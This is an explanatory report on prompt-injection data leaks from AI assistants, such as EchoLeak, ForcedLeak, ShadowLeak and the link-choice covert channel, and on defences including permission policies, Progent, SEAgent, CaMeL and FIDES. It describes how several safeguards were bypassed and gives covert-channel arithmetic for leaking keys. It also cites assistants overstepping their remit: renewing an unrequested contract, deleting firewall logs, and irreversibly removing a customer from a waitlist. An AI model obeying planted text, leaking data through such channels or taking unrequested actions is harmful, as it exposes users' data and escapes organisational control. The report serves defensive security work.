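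EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved a permitted service that relayed requests. Copilot answers employees' questions using the company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider's email could make Copilot leak this data. The attack was *zero-click*, meaning the victim didn't need to open a link or approve anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

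Three safeguards failed in turn. A prompt-injection classifier missed the email because its instructions read as though written for a human. A filter for removing external links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing one, so an answer could include an image whose address contained private data. The program displaying the answer would try to load that image automatically.

The last safeguard was a *content security policy*, a browser rule that here listed the domains images could load from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

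Ravia's team at the security firm Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) cites Microsoft's statement that there was no evidence that real attackers had exploited it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

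Salesforce restricted where its Agentforce assistants could load images from, but its list of allowed domains included one whose registration had expired. The assistants work with customer records, some of which come from public enquiry forms on company websites. In ForcedLeak, which the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025, text submitted through such a form could make the assistant put customer data into an image address. Noma's researchers registered the expired domain and received the data.

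Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a severity of 9.4. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, stopped its assistants from sending output to untrusted addresses. The list of trusted addresses was presumably safe when Salesforce wrote it, but it became unsafe without anyone editing it.

Google made a different mistake in Antigravity, its programming tool. Willison reports that the default allowlist for the tool's browser included a public website that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there. An attacker could capture requests just by using the site as intended.

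Similar leaks have continued. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded new flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, again through public forms. Both companies patched them. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have allowed data theft with one click. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that the exposed data included login codes. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively named ReLeak.

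### When another program makes the request

In EchoLeak, Copilot only wrote an answer, and the program that displayed the answer made the request to the attacker's server. Sandboxing the code that an assistant runs would not have helped, because the request came from outside the sandbox.

The Copilot Cowork flaw had the same cause, since the user's own mail or chat program requested images, and those requests leaked links to her files. Microsoft's documentation says that the assistant asks for permission before it sends an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that messages to the user herself were an exception, and that she had no option to review them before they were sent. The leaked links worked without a login, so anyone who had one could open the file.

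The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The assistant's activity log showed that it had sent a message but not what the message contained. PromptArmor published the finding as a risk in the product's design, because each feature is harmless on its own. Sending a message to oneself normally needs no approval, and mail programs have displayed external images for decades.

Microsoft's customers could reduce the damage by blocking downloads of sensitive files, but this would also stop employees from printing or syncing those files, or opening them in the Office apps. Cutting employees' computers off from outside websites would also have stopped the image requests, but it would have disrupted much more of their work. PromptArmor found a similar weakness in chat apps such as Slack and Telegram, which may request a linked page to show a preview, so data in the link's address can leak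 as soon as the assistant replies.

Some requests that leak data never pass through the company's network, so blocking its outbound connections can't stop them. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research send inbox data to an attacker's website, and this worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the employee's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no trace of these requests, because they came from OpenAI's servers.

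A company can't use its own firewall to control an assistant's outbound connections if the assistant runs on someone else's servers. It has to rely on the provider's settings, which may not be enough. Ravia believed that no setting available to administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Running the assistant on an employee's computer doesn't necessarily let the company monitor it either. Cowork, for example, runs in a virtual machine that also keeps out the security software companies use to watch for intrusions. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

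### Leaking a key by choosing links

An assistant can leak data without putting any of it into a web address. Anthropic originally restricted Claude's web fetch tool, which reads web pages, to exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. This prevented the model from composing an address that contained private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched.

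In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this exception. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Claude opened only addresses that the site supplied, but its choice of links revealed the information. Anthropic removed the exception.

An assistant that can open only permitted links can still leak data through its choice of link, which is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. Suppose it can open any of 32 links, and an attacker can see which one it opens. Since 32 is 2⁵, each choice can reveal 5 bits, so the assistant could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 26 choices (128 ÷ 5 = 25.6, rounded up).

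A choice among *N* links reveals log₂ *N* bits. Reducing the number of links gives limited protection, because halving it removes only one bit per choice. Leaking a 128-bit key takes 32 choices with 16 links and 128 choices with two. An attacker who provides 1,024 links needs only 13 choices.

OpenAI's defence against leaks through web addresses is only partial. ChatGPT automatically fetches an address only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning. This prevents ChatGPT from automatically fetching a new address made up to contain a secret. However, an attacker can publish many pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and let each page stand for a letter or a number, so that the pages ChatGPT fetches spell out the secret. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI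 Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this problem.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing the assistant from opening the same address twice in a session. With 32 links, this would limit the total leak to about 119 bits if the attacker sees the order of the requests. That does little to protect a 128-bit key, because the attacker would have only about 500 possibilities left to try. If the attacker can't see the order, they learn only which links the assistant opened, at most 32 bits. Both limits rise if the attacker publishes more pages.

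Limiting the number of requests has a similar effect. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) noted that ChatGPT could open only ten addresses per prompt, so the researchers' attack could leak only ten characters at a time. Ten choices among 32 links reveal 50 bits, so the key would take three prompts. A contract of 30,000 characters, leaked at one character per link, would take 3,000 prompts. Request limits therefore protect long documents much better than passwords and keys. Those are safer if the assistant never has them, and Cowork keeps the user's login credentials outside its virtual machine for this reason.

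Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that an ordinary-looking message to a permitted recipient can carry hidden data in its wording or timing. An allowlist lets the message through because the recipient is approved, and a scanner that looks for recognisable secrets finds none. Some leakage is unavoidable, because an assistant can reveal one bit by whether it sends a message. Metere therefore limits the rate of leakage by giving each destination a budget for suspicious content and delaying or blocking messages that exceed it. The system removed all measurable leakage from most of the channels tested, but Metere built the test encodings, and an attacker might find a better one.

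Lampson's stricter solution was to let a program's user determine everything the program puts into such channels. A user browsing through an assistant would then have to choose every page herself, which is much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Damage inside the company

Even perfect blocking of outbound connections would protect only against data theft. A hijacked assistant could still tell an accounts clerk that a false invoice matches an order, and she might approve the payment. OpenAI warns that planted text can produce wrong answers even in its Lockdown Mode.

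The assistant could also alter or delete internal records. Blocking outbound connections wouldn't prevent this, because the finance system is inside the company and the assistant needs access to it to do its job. Anthropic likewise accepts that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder the user has shared with Cowork.

Messages to colleagues are a third route. Anthropic's staff discovered this when they posted the working prompt from the February test on Slack, the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own assistants read Slack. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an assistant picked up the prompt. An internal message can also carry stolen data to an assistant with live web access, which could then send it outside. Lampson's condition for safely calling another program applies here, so a locked-down assistant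 is confined only if every assistant it can write to is either trustworthy or also locked down.

Preventing these harms requires limits on what the assistant may do with the systems it can reach. Cowork has a simple version of this for folders, which a user can share as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would stop the assistant from deleting the accounts clerk's invoices, but not from changing the amounts on them.

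## How narrowly can an assistant's permissions be drawn?

An assistant can only do damage with the permissions it holds, so a company can protect its internal records by granting it fewer permissions. The accounts assistant works under the employee's login, so it has all of her permissions, most of which have nothing to do with matching invoices.

### Whose rights does the assistant use?

The simplest way to connect an assistant is to let it inherit its user's rights. The assistant then can't open anything the user couldn't, but companies accumulate files that someone shared with the whole staff by mistake, such as a salary spreadsheet in an old project folder. The user may never have opened the spreadsheet because she doesn't know it exists, but an assistant that searches everything she can open may find it in seconds. An attacker whose planted text steers the search can choose what the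 assistant looks for.

A company can instead give the assistant its own identity with fewer rights. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how this would work. When an employee requests a task, the system creates a token that identifies the employee, the assistant and the task's purpose. The assistant's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action, and the resource runs its own check before allowing the action. The company can then withdraw the assistant's access without locking out the employee, and its logs show which of them made a change. To stop a compromised assistant, the company must still both end the task and revoke the credentials, because ending the task may leave valid credentials behind and revoking them doesn't stop work already under way.

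A separate identity can make things worse if its rights are broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes an assistant that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". He has no right to delete those logs, but the assistant does, so it deletes them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. A company can prevent it by allowing an action only if the employee and the assistant both have the right to take it.

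The same guidance warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design these systems, but it gives no figures. Its examples are a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks, and its summary table lists excessive privilege as a cause in six of them. The text adds a seventh, the ChatGPT memory flaw, because the app could contact any server even when the user's request didn't call for it. Broad permissions have contributed to real failures, but these cases can't show how common such permissions are, since the researchers selected attacks that had worked.

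### Why a phone's permission list doesn't fit

Phones already limit what untrusted programs can do. An Android developer chooses from a fixed set of permissions, such as access to the camera or contacts, and the user can see which ones the app requests. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this works because an app generally does one job. Anyone who doubts that an app needs a permission can examine its code to see what the permission is for.

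An assistant has no fixed job and no code that describes the job in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to add a comment to issue 745 in a software project, reporting that the work is done. The assistant needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant no longer needs permission to comment. The system could erase the conversation and work out new permissions, which is secure but loses what the assistant has learned. Or it could adjust the old permissions while the assistant still has strangers' text in its context, and that text might influence the adjustment.

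An accounts clerk might ask an assistant to match invoices and "deal with the replies". One supplier may want a copy of an order and another a corrected delivery address, so the permissions the assistant needs depend on emails the clerk hasn't read yet. A list broad enough for every possible reply would also be useful to an attacker, but a narrow one would leave much of the work undone. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written permission lists quickly become inadequate for this reason.

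### From a sentence to a tool call

Companies usually write their rules in ordinary language, such as "do not share sensitive data". The reference monitor receives only a tool call, such as a request to send a certain text to a certain address. It cannot determine from the call whether the text is sensitive or whether sending it counts as sharing. Someone first has to translate the rule into conditions that code can check, perhaps by listing the confidential folders and the approved recipients.

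A permission can allow more or less than developers intend. Claude Code's developers once let its model run certain commands without asking the user, including ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that ping also looks up the other computer's name, and that this lookup could carry stolen data to an outside server.

OpenAI describes a case in which an action meets every technical condition but is still wrong. An invoice assistant detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked it to sign one. Conventional payment software would have stopped, because renewals fall outside its rules.

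*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes automatically translating written rules into formal policies and then verifying the result. Each policy would have to agree with its written rule about every action in every situation the assistant could reach. No program can check this directly, because the written rule is ambiguous. The paper therefore recommends that designers first define words like "sensitive" and "trusted", and it treats the rest as an open research problem.

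### How Progent checks each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a reference monitor whose policies can change during a task. Each policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a particular tool under conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow the email tool only if the recipient is a named colleague. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a pattern in text. When the assistant calls a tool, ordinary code checks the "forbid" rules and then the "allow" rules. It refuses any call that matches no rule and normally returns the reason, so that the assistant can try another way to finish the task.

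People write fixed general rules that apply to every task, and a language model writes additional rules for each task from the user's request. The model can propose changes to the task rules as the assistant gathers more information, but task rules can't allow anything the general rules forbid. A company could use the general rules to protect its payment system.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks her assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a second policy that also lets the assistant read recent mail, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. Once the assistant has looked up the name, a third policy limits the messages to that recipient. One of the recent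 emails contains planted instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the assistant to send email, so Progent refuses the call, and the assistant goes on to post the summary.

The planted text might also persuade the model to propose a rule that allows the email tool. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a program called an SMT solver that can decide whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the solver checks whether

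*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

where *P′* is the proposed policy. If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. The assistant's permissions can therefore only shrink between one approval and the next, however badly an attacker has misled the model.

The solver can't distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. Alice's to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrived by email and both called for new permissions, so someone has to decide which one the user would want. Automatic narrowing can also do harm if the current policy is loose. If the policy allows messages to anyone, planted text could lead the model to restrict recipients to the attacker, and the solver would accept the change.

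### A policy for the accounts office

A Progent-style policy for the morning's invoices might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read an email | Allow if it arrived since the last working day |
| Look up an order | Allow if the order is open |
| Record an invoice as matched | Allow if the order number is on this morning's list of open orders |
| Save a draft reply | Allow if the recipient's address is on a supplier record |
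| Send an email | Forbid |
| Change a supplier record | Forbid |
| Anything else | Refuse |

Suppose an attacker's email tells the assistant to replace a supplier's bank account number. If the assistant doesn't have permission to change supplier records, the call fails even if the email fools the assistant. The attacker can't bypass this restriction with better wording, because the code that enforces it doesn't use the email's text.

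Now suppose the attacker is a real supplier with an open order that hasn't delivered the goods. It sends an invoice for the right amount, along with text designed to mislead the assistant into treating the goods as delivered. The assistant records a match. Because it used a permitted tool on a permitted order, the monitor doesn't flag the match, and the company may pay for goods it never received.

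A better list would prevent this fraud. If ordinary software compiled the list from orders the warehouse had recorded as delivered, the invoice would fail the check. Narrow permissions work best when the company already has reliable records of the relevant facts. They help less with questions such as whether a supplier has a good reason for charging more than the agreed price. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they left out of their tests two attacks that tried to steer a travel assistant towards a different but genuine hotel.

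### When a model writes the policy

Few companies could have someone write a policy like this for every request. A model can do it in seconds, and at the start of a task it sees only the user's request and the list of tools, so an outsider cannot mislead it. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. A policy written from the request alone cut this to 2.5%, and updating the policy during the task cut it to 1.0%, while the assistant remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

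However, these results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack success rate depended on how well the policy-writing model, usually GPT-4o from 2024, resisted the planted text. Progent also tested three adaptive attacks, some of which told the model to widen the policy, and these raised the success rate only slightly. The result is encouraging, but it is evidence about the model's behavior, and the monitor was supposed to remove the need to rely on that behavior.

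No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do. But Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any malicious address, and a busy employee may be less careful.

Even without an attacker, the guarantee is weaker when a model writes the policy, because the monitor reliably enforces the rules it has, but these may not be the rules the user needed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that there is no precise specification to check a model's policies against, so nobody can prove that they grant the least privilege. Most of the remaining failures on ASB occurred because the model allowed attackers' tools with names and descriptions close to those of genuine ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the attack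 success rate to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen them. The solver finds updates that expand permissions, but this addresses the second objection only if someone reviews them. In the browser sandbox ceLLMate, the model only chooses among hand-written policies, so a wrong choice may still grant too much, but it can't grant a permission that nobody considered.

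### Fixed rules based on labels

A company could write rules for kinds of tools instead of a policy for each task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with *mandatory access control*, in which central rules apply to every program, whatever the program itself would allow. The paper's system, SEAgent, gives each tool five labels: what the tool acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes something; how sensitive the action is; whether the tool's output is trustworthy; and whether that output is private. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

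During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, assistants, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to that tool with its policies. Each policy specifies a path, conditions on the labels, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If none match, it allows the call, whereas Progent would refuse it.

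SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection denies an action if the assistant has used a tool that returns unfiltered outside content, the new action writes or executes something, and its sensitivity is moderate or high. The rule can be applied without knowing what the user asked for. A similar rule covers attacks that pass through several assistants. In one case Ji and colleagues worked through, a web-browsing assistant from an unverified source asked a trusted assistant to unlock the front door. SEAgent blocked the request because the path began with the unverified assistant.

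SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an assistant with no defence. It also stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 labelled tools.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, with mixed results. When each task came as a single request, SEAgent scored slightly higher than the undefended assistant on one-tool tasks (74.7% against 70.3%) but lower on two-tool tasks (71.3% against 79.3%). When the tasks came as conversations and SEAgent's memory system was on, it scored 50.0% on two-tool tasks, against 74.4% for the undefended assistant. Usefulness fell little in a further test with several assistants, but the researchers had switched off the policies, so that test can't show how the policies affect usefulness.

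SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, the assistant had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let planted text through.

This choice would arise with every message the accounts assistant handles, because incoming mail is unfiltered outside content and recording a match writes to the finance system. If the company labels that action as moderately sensitive, SEAgent blocks the whole job. If the company labels it as low, planted text can trigger any match. The company could add an exception for this one path, or have SEAgent ask the clerk. But she can choose to always allow that pattern, and SEAgent will then stop asking about later messages that take the same path.

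### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can also limit an assistant's permissions before they write any detailed policy. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an assistant at most two of three properties within a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes something or communicates externally.

An assistant that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check, rather than autonomously. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] includes making changes as well as communicating externally, so the rule also covers an attack that redirects a payment.

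Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. If the assistant can access sensitive data and send messages freely, it could read only mail from trustworthy senders. If it can read any mail and send messages freely, it would have no access to sensitive data. If it can read both strangers' mail and the private inbox, it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. An assistant may also change configuration partway through, for example by researching a topic on the open web and then permanently giving up outside communication before it opens internal files.

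The accounts assistant needs all three properties because it reads strangers' invoices, reads confidential orders and records matches. The policy in the table above forbids sending email and changing bank details, but it still breaks the rule because recording a match changes the finance system. Accepting mail only from known suppliers would nominally remove [A], but it wouldn't stop a dishonest supplier or someone who had broken into a supplier's mailbox.

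The rule is coarse. It treats access to one order like access to the whole finance folder, and recording a match like making a payment, so narrowing permissions within a category doesn't help a company satisfy it. Evoke Security (2025) objects that some of the permitted combinations limit what the assistant can do, while others shift the burden to users. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and concedes that a user might blindly confirm a warning. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background work where nobody is available to approve actions.

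The rule doesn't cover an assistant's own mistakes either. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The assistant was acting on its user's request. A narrower permission, such as one to change only that user's bookings, would have protected the other customer.

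### What six national agencies advise

The guidance from the Australian agency and its partners is stricter than Meta's rule. It advises organisations never to give an assistant broad or unrestricted access, and to use assistants only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, the guidance came out on 1 May with the backing of the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

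The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each assistant to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. Its credentials should expire when the job ends, and it should lose any extra rights as soon as it finishes the step that needed them. It must not be able to change its own permissions. The system's designers or operators, not the assistant, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

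The agencies also want a permission check on every request. In their example, a customer support assistant receives broad access at start-up and keeps it without further checks. An attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool and uses the old approval to reach account functions. Because the company hasn't separated its assistants properly, the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

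A company would struggle to apply all of this to the accounts assistant. Supplier payments are sensitive and not low-risk, so the general advice rules the assistant out. But the document also recommends special credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which implies that some assistants will take such actions. It doesn't say whether tight enough permissions could make a sensitive task acceptable. It also recommends a second assistant to check new tasks against policy, although a model is a poor reference monitor. It lists dozens of practices without evidence about which prevent the most harm.

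OpenAI warns that limits strict enough to make legitimate work difficult may drive employees to tools with less oversight. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider use of assistants, but the risk is plausible. A clerk whose approved assistant refuses half her requests could paste company invoices into a personal chatbot account.

The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. In the accounts office, conventional software could match every invoice whose supplier, order number and amount agree with the company's records. The assistant would then need access only to the orders behind the remaining invoices.

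## Can the part that reads untrusted text be kept apart from the part that acts?

Even with narrow permissions, the same model reads untrusted text, such as a stranger's invoice, and chooses the next tool call. If separate models did these jobs, planted text could mislead the model that reads, but it would never reach the model that can act.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's email but wouldn't obey an email telling it to delete his inbox.

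The quarantined model can't safely pass its summary of a malicious email straight to the privileged model, because the summary might repeat the planted instructions. An ordinary program, the controller, therefore stores the summary and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as $SUMMARY. The privileged model can put $SUMMARY in an outgoing email without seeing the text, and the controller fills in the text when it sends the email.

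*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the simplest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In *plan-then-execute*, the assistant fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A *map-reduce* design gives each document to a separate model. In the paper's example, each model answers only whether its file contains an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly counted as containing one.

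The researchers think a general-purpose assistant built on the current kind of language model is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building assistants that can do less.

The Dual LLM pattern does not stop planted text from changing the data a plan uses. Suppose a user says, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting." The privileged model plans to get Bob's address from the meeting notes, and the quarantined model extracts it. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the document will go there even though the plan is correct.

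### Paying the invoice Anna emailed

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addressed this gap in 2025. As Willison explains, it converts the user's command into a short program in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of every step. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose the accounts clerk says, "Pay the invoice Anna emailed," and Anna works for a supplier. The planning model sees only this sentence and the list of tools. It might write this plan:

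1. Find Anna's company in the supplier records.
2. Find the latest email with an invoice from the address on that record.
3. Have the quarantined model copy the order number and amount from the invoice.
4. Look up the order with that number.
5. Pay the amount to the account on the supplier record.

As the interpreter runs the plan, it builds up these labels:

| Value | Sources on its label |
|---|---|
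| Account number on the supplier record | The company |
| Email and invoice | The company, Anna |
| Order number and amount from the invoice | The company, Anna |
| Order found in step 4 | The company, Anna |

The order is the company's own record, but Anna is on its label because her invoice determined which order the assistant looked up.

Before step 5, the interpreter checks the payment against a policy. The company might require the account number to come only from its own records. It might accept an amount whose label includes Anna if the order is open, belongs to her company and is for the same amount. If both conditions hold, the payment goes ahead.

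If the email contains planted text with a different account number, the text has no effect, because the plan takes the account number from the supplier record. The labels also protect against a badly written plan. If the plan had taken the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would have found Anna on the number's label and refused the payment.

### How labels spread

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, whose basic rule is that an output carries the union of its inputs' labels. If a value *y* depends on *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

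*sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)*

A label can also list the people who may read a value. These lists shrink as data is combined, because a reader needs permission for every input:

*readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)*

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two documents. If A, B and C may read the first and B, C and D may read the second, only B and C may read a text that combines them.

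Ordinary programs handle values separately, so the labels on those values can stay fairly precise. A language model mixes everything in its context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a system currently has to assume each output depends on all of the model's input. This leads to *label explosion*, in which nearly every value carries nearly every label.

The accounts assistant would reach this point within one morning. Suppose each overnight email may be read only by its sender and the clerk. Once the model has read emails from two suppliers, only the clerk may read anything it writes. The assistant can't send either supplier even a reply that says "thank you", because the system can't rule out that the reply contains something from the other supplier's email.

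Two kinds of approved exception can reopen some of these paths. *Declassification* permits a specific release of confidential data, such as telling a supplier the status of its own order. *Endorsement* lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, as the policy for Anna's invoice did when it accepted an amount that matched an open order. An attacker can try to exploit either kind of exception. A digital signature can help justify an exception, but it proves only who wrote a document, which may still be wrong.

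Researchers are also looking for more precise labels. One approach identifies which messages influenced the model's answer and generates the answer again from those messages alone. Another removes or changes an input and measures how the model's actions change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats tracking labels through a model as an open problem.

### How FIDES keeps labels from spreading

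Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the data would add a restriction, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Otherwise, the model sees the data itself. The model can therefore read the trusted parts of a record without seeing the untrusted parts.

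Unlike a fixed plan, this lets the model choose its next step as it goes along. Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create the calendar event. FIDES can handle this in five steps:

1. It fetches the emails and hides them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, and FIDES forces the answer to be "yes" or "no".
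3. The planning model sees the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a company could endorse yes-or-no answers from untrusted emails while still refusing free text.

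FIDES checks each tool call against two main rules. An important action may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Data may be sent only if everyone who will see it has permission to read it. The second rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a successful injection can reveal.

Its formal guarantee covers only direct copying of data. If the assistant contacts one supplier when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, neither message contains the figure, but an attacker who sees which message was sent learns something about it. Blocking such *implicit flows* would require forbidding almost every outgoing call once the assistant has read something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The guarantee also excludes leaks through timing, and it holds only if the user's request, the tool descriptions and the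 labels are sound.

### Short hints in Twin Agent

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design that allows more communication between the two parts. An *Explore Agent* reads everything but can't take important actions, while a *Safe Agent* can take them but doesn't see the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next.

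The hints can be short because the two agents already share most of the context. A programming assistant fixing a reported fault, for example, may need only a sentence about where to look at each step, not the whole report. The researchers believe that attacks on the strongest models need long passages of text, so a short hint should be too small to carry one. As a second check, another language model blocks hints that look suspicious.

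This is a much weaker barrier than a yes-or-no answer. A 100-character hint, drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, can carry about 657 bits, and the Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step. One hint could easily contain a false bank account number. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. The figures for CaMeL with o3 come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). The FIDES figures are averages over the benchmark's four kinds of task.

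| Year | Defence | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | o3 | 84% | – |
| 2025 | CaMeL | o3 | 77% | None |
| 2025 | None | GPT-4o | 84% | 152 |
| 2025 | FIDES | GPT-4o | 50% | None |
| 2026 | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| 2026 | CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| 2026 | Twin Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.9% | 0.1% |

How much separation reduces task completion depends heavily on the model that writes the plan. CaMeL lowered completion by seven percentage points with o3, a reasoning model, but by half with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini result is slightly worse because Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of ten, but they put its originally reported completion rate at only about 35%. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which was better at using variables. All of these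 models are now old, so current ones would probably lose less.

The FIDES tests also measured how much spreading labels can reduce task completion. When Costa and colleagues applied the same rules to an ordinary assistant, without hiding anything in variables, it completed 42% of tasks on average. Its score on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. A stricter version of FIDES, which hid every tool result and never let the model inspect them, completed 46%. Hiding data therefore added about four points with GPT-4o, and letting the model inspect hidden data in controlled ways added about four more.

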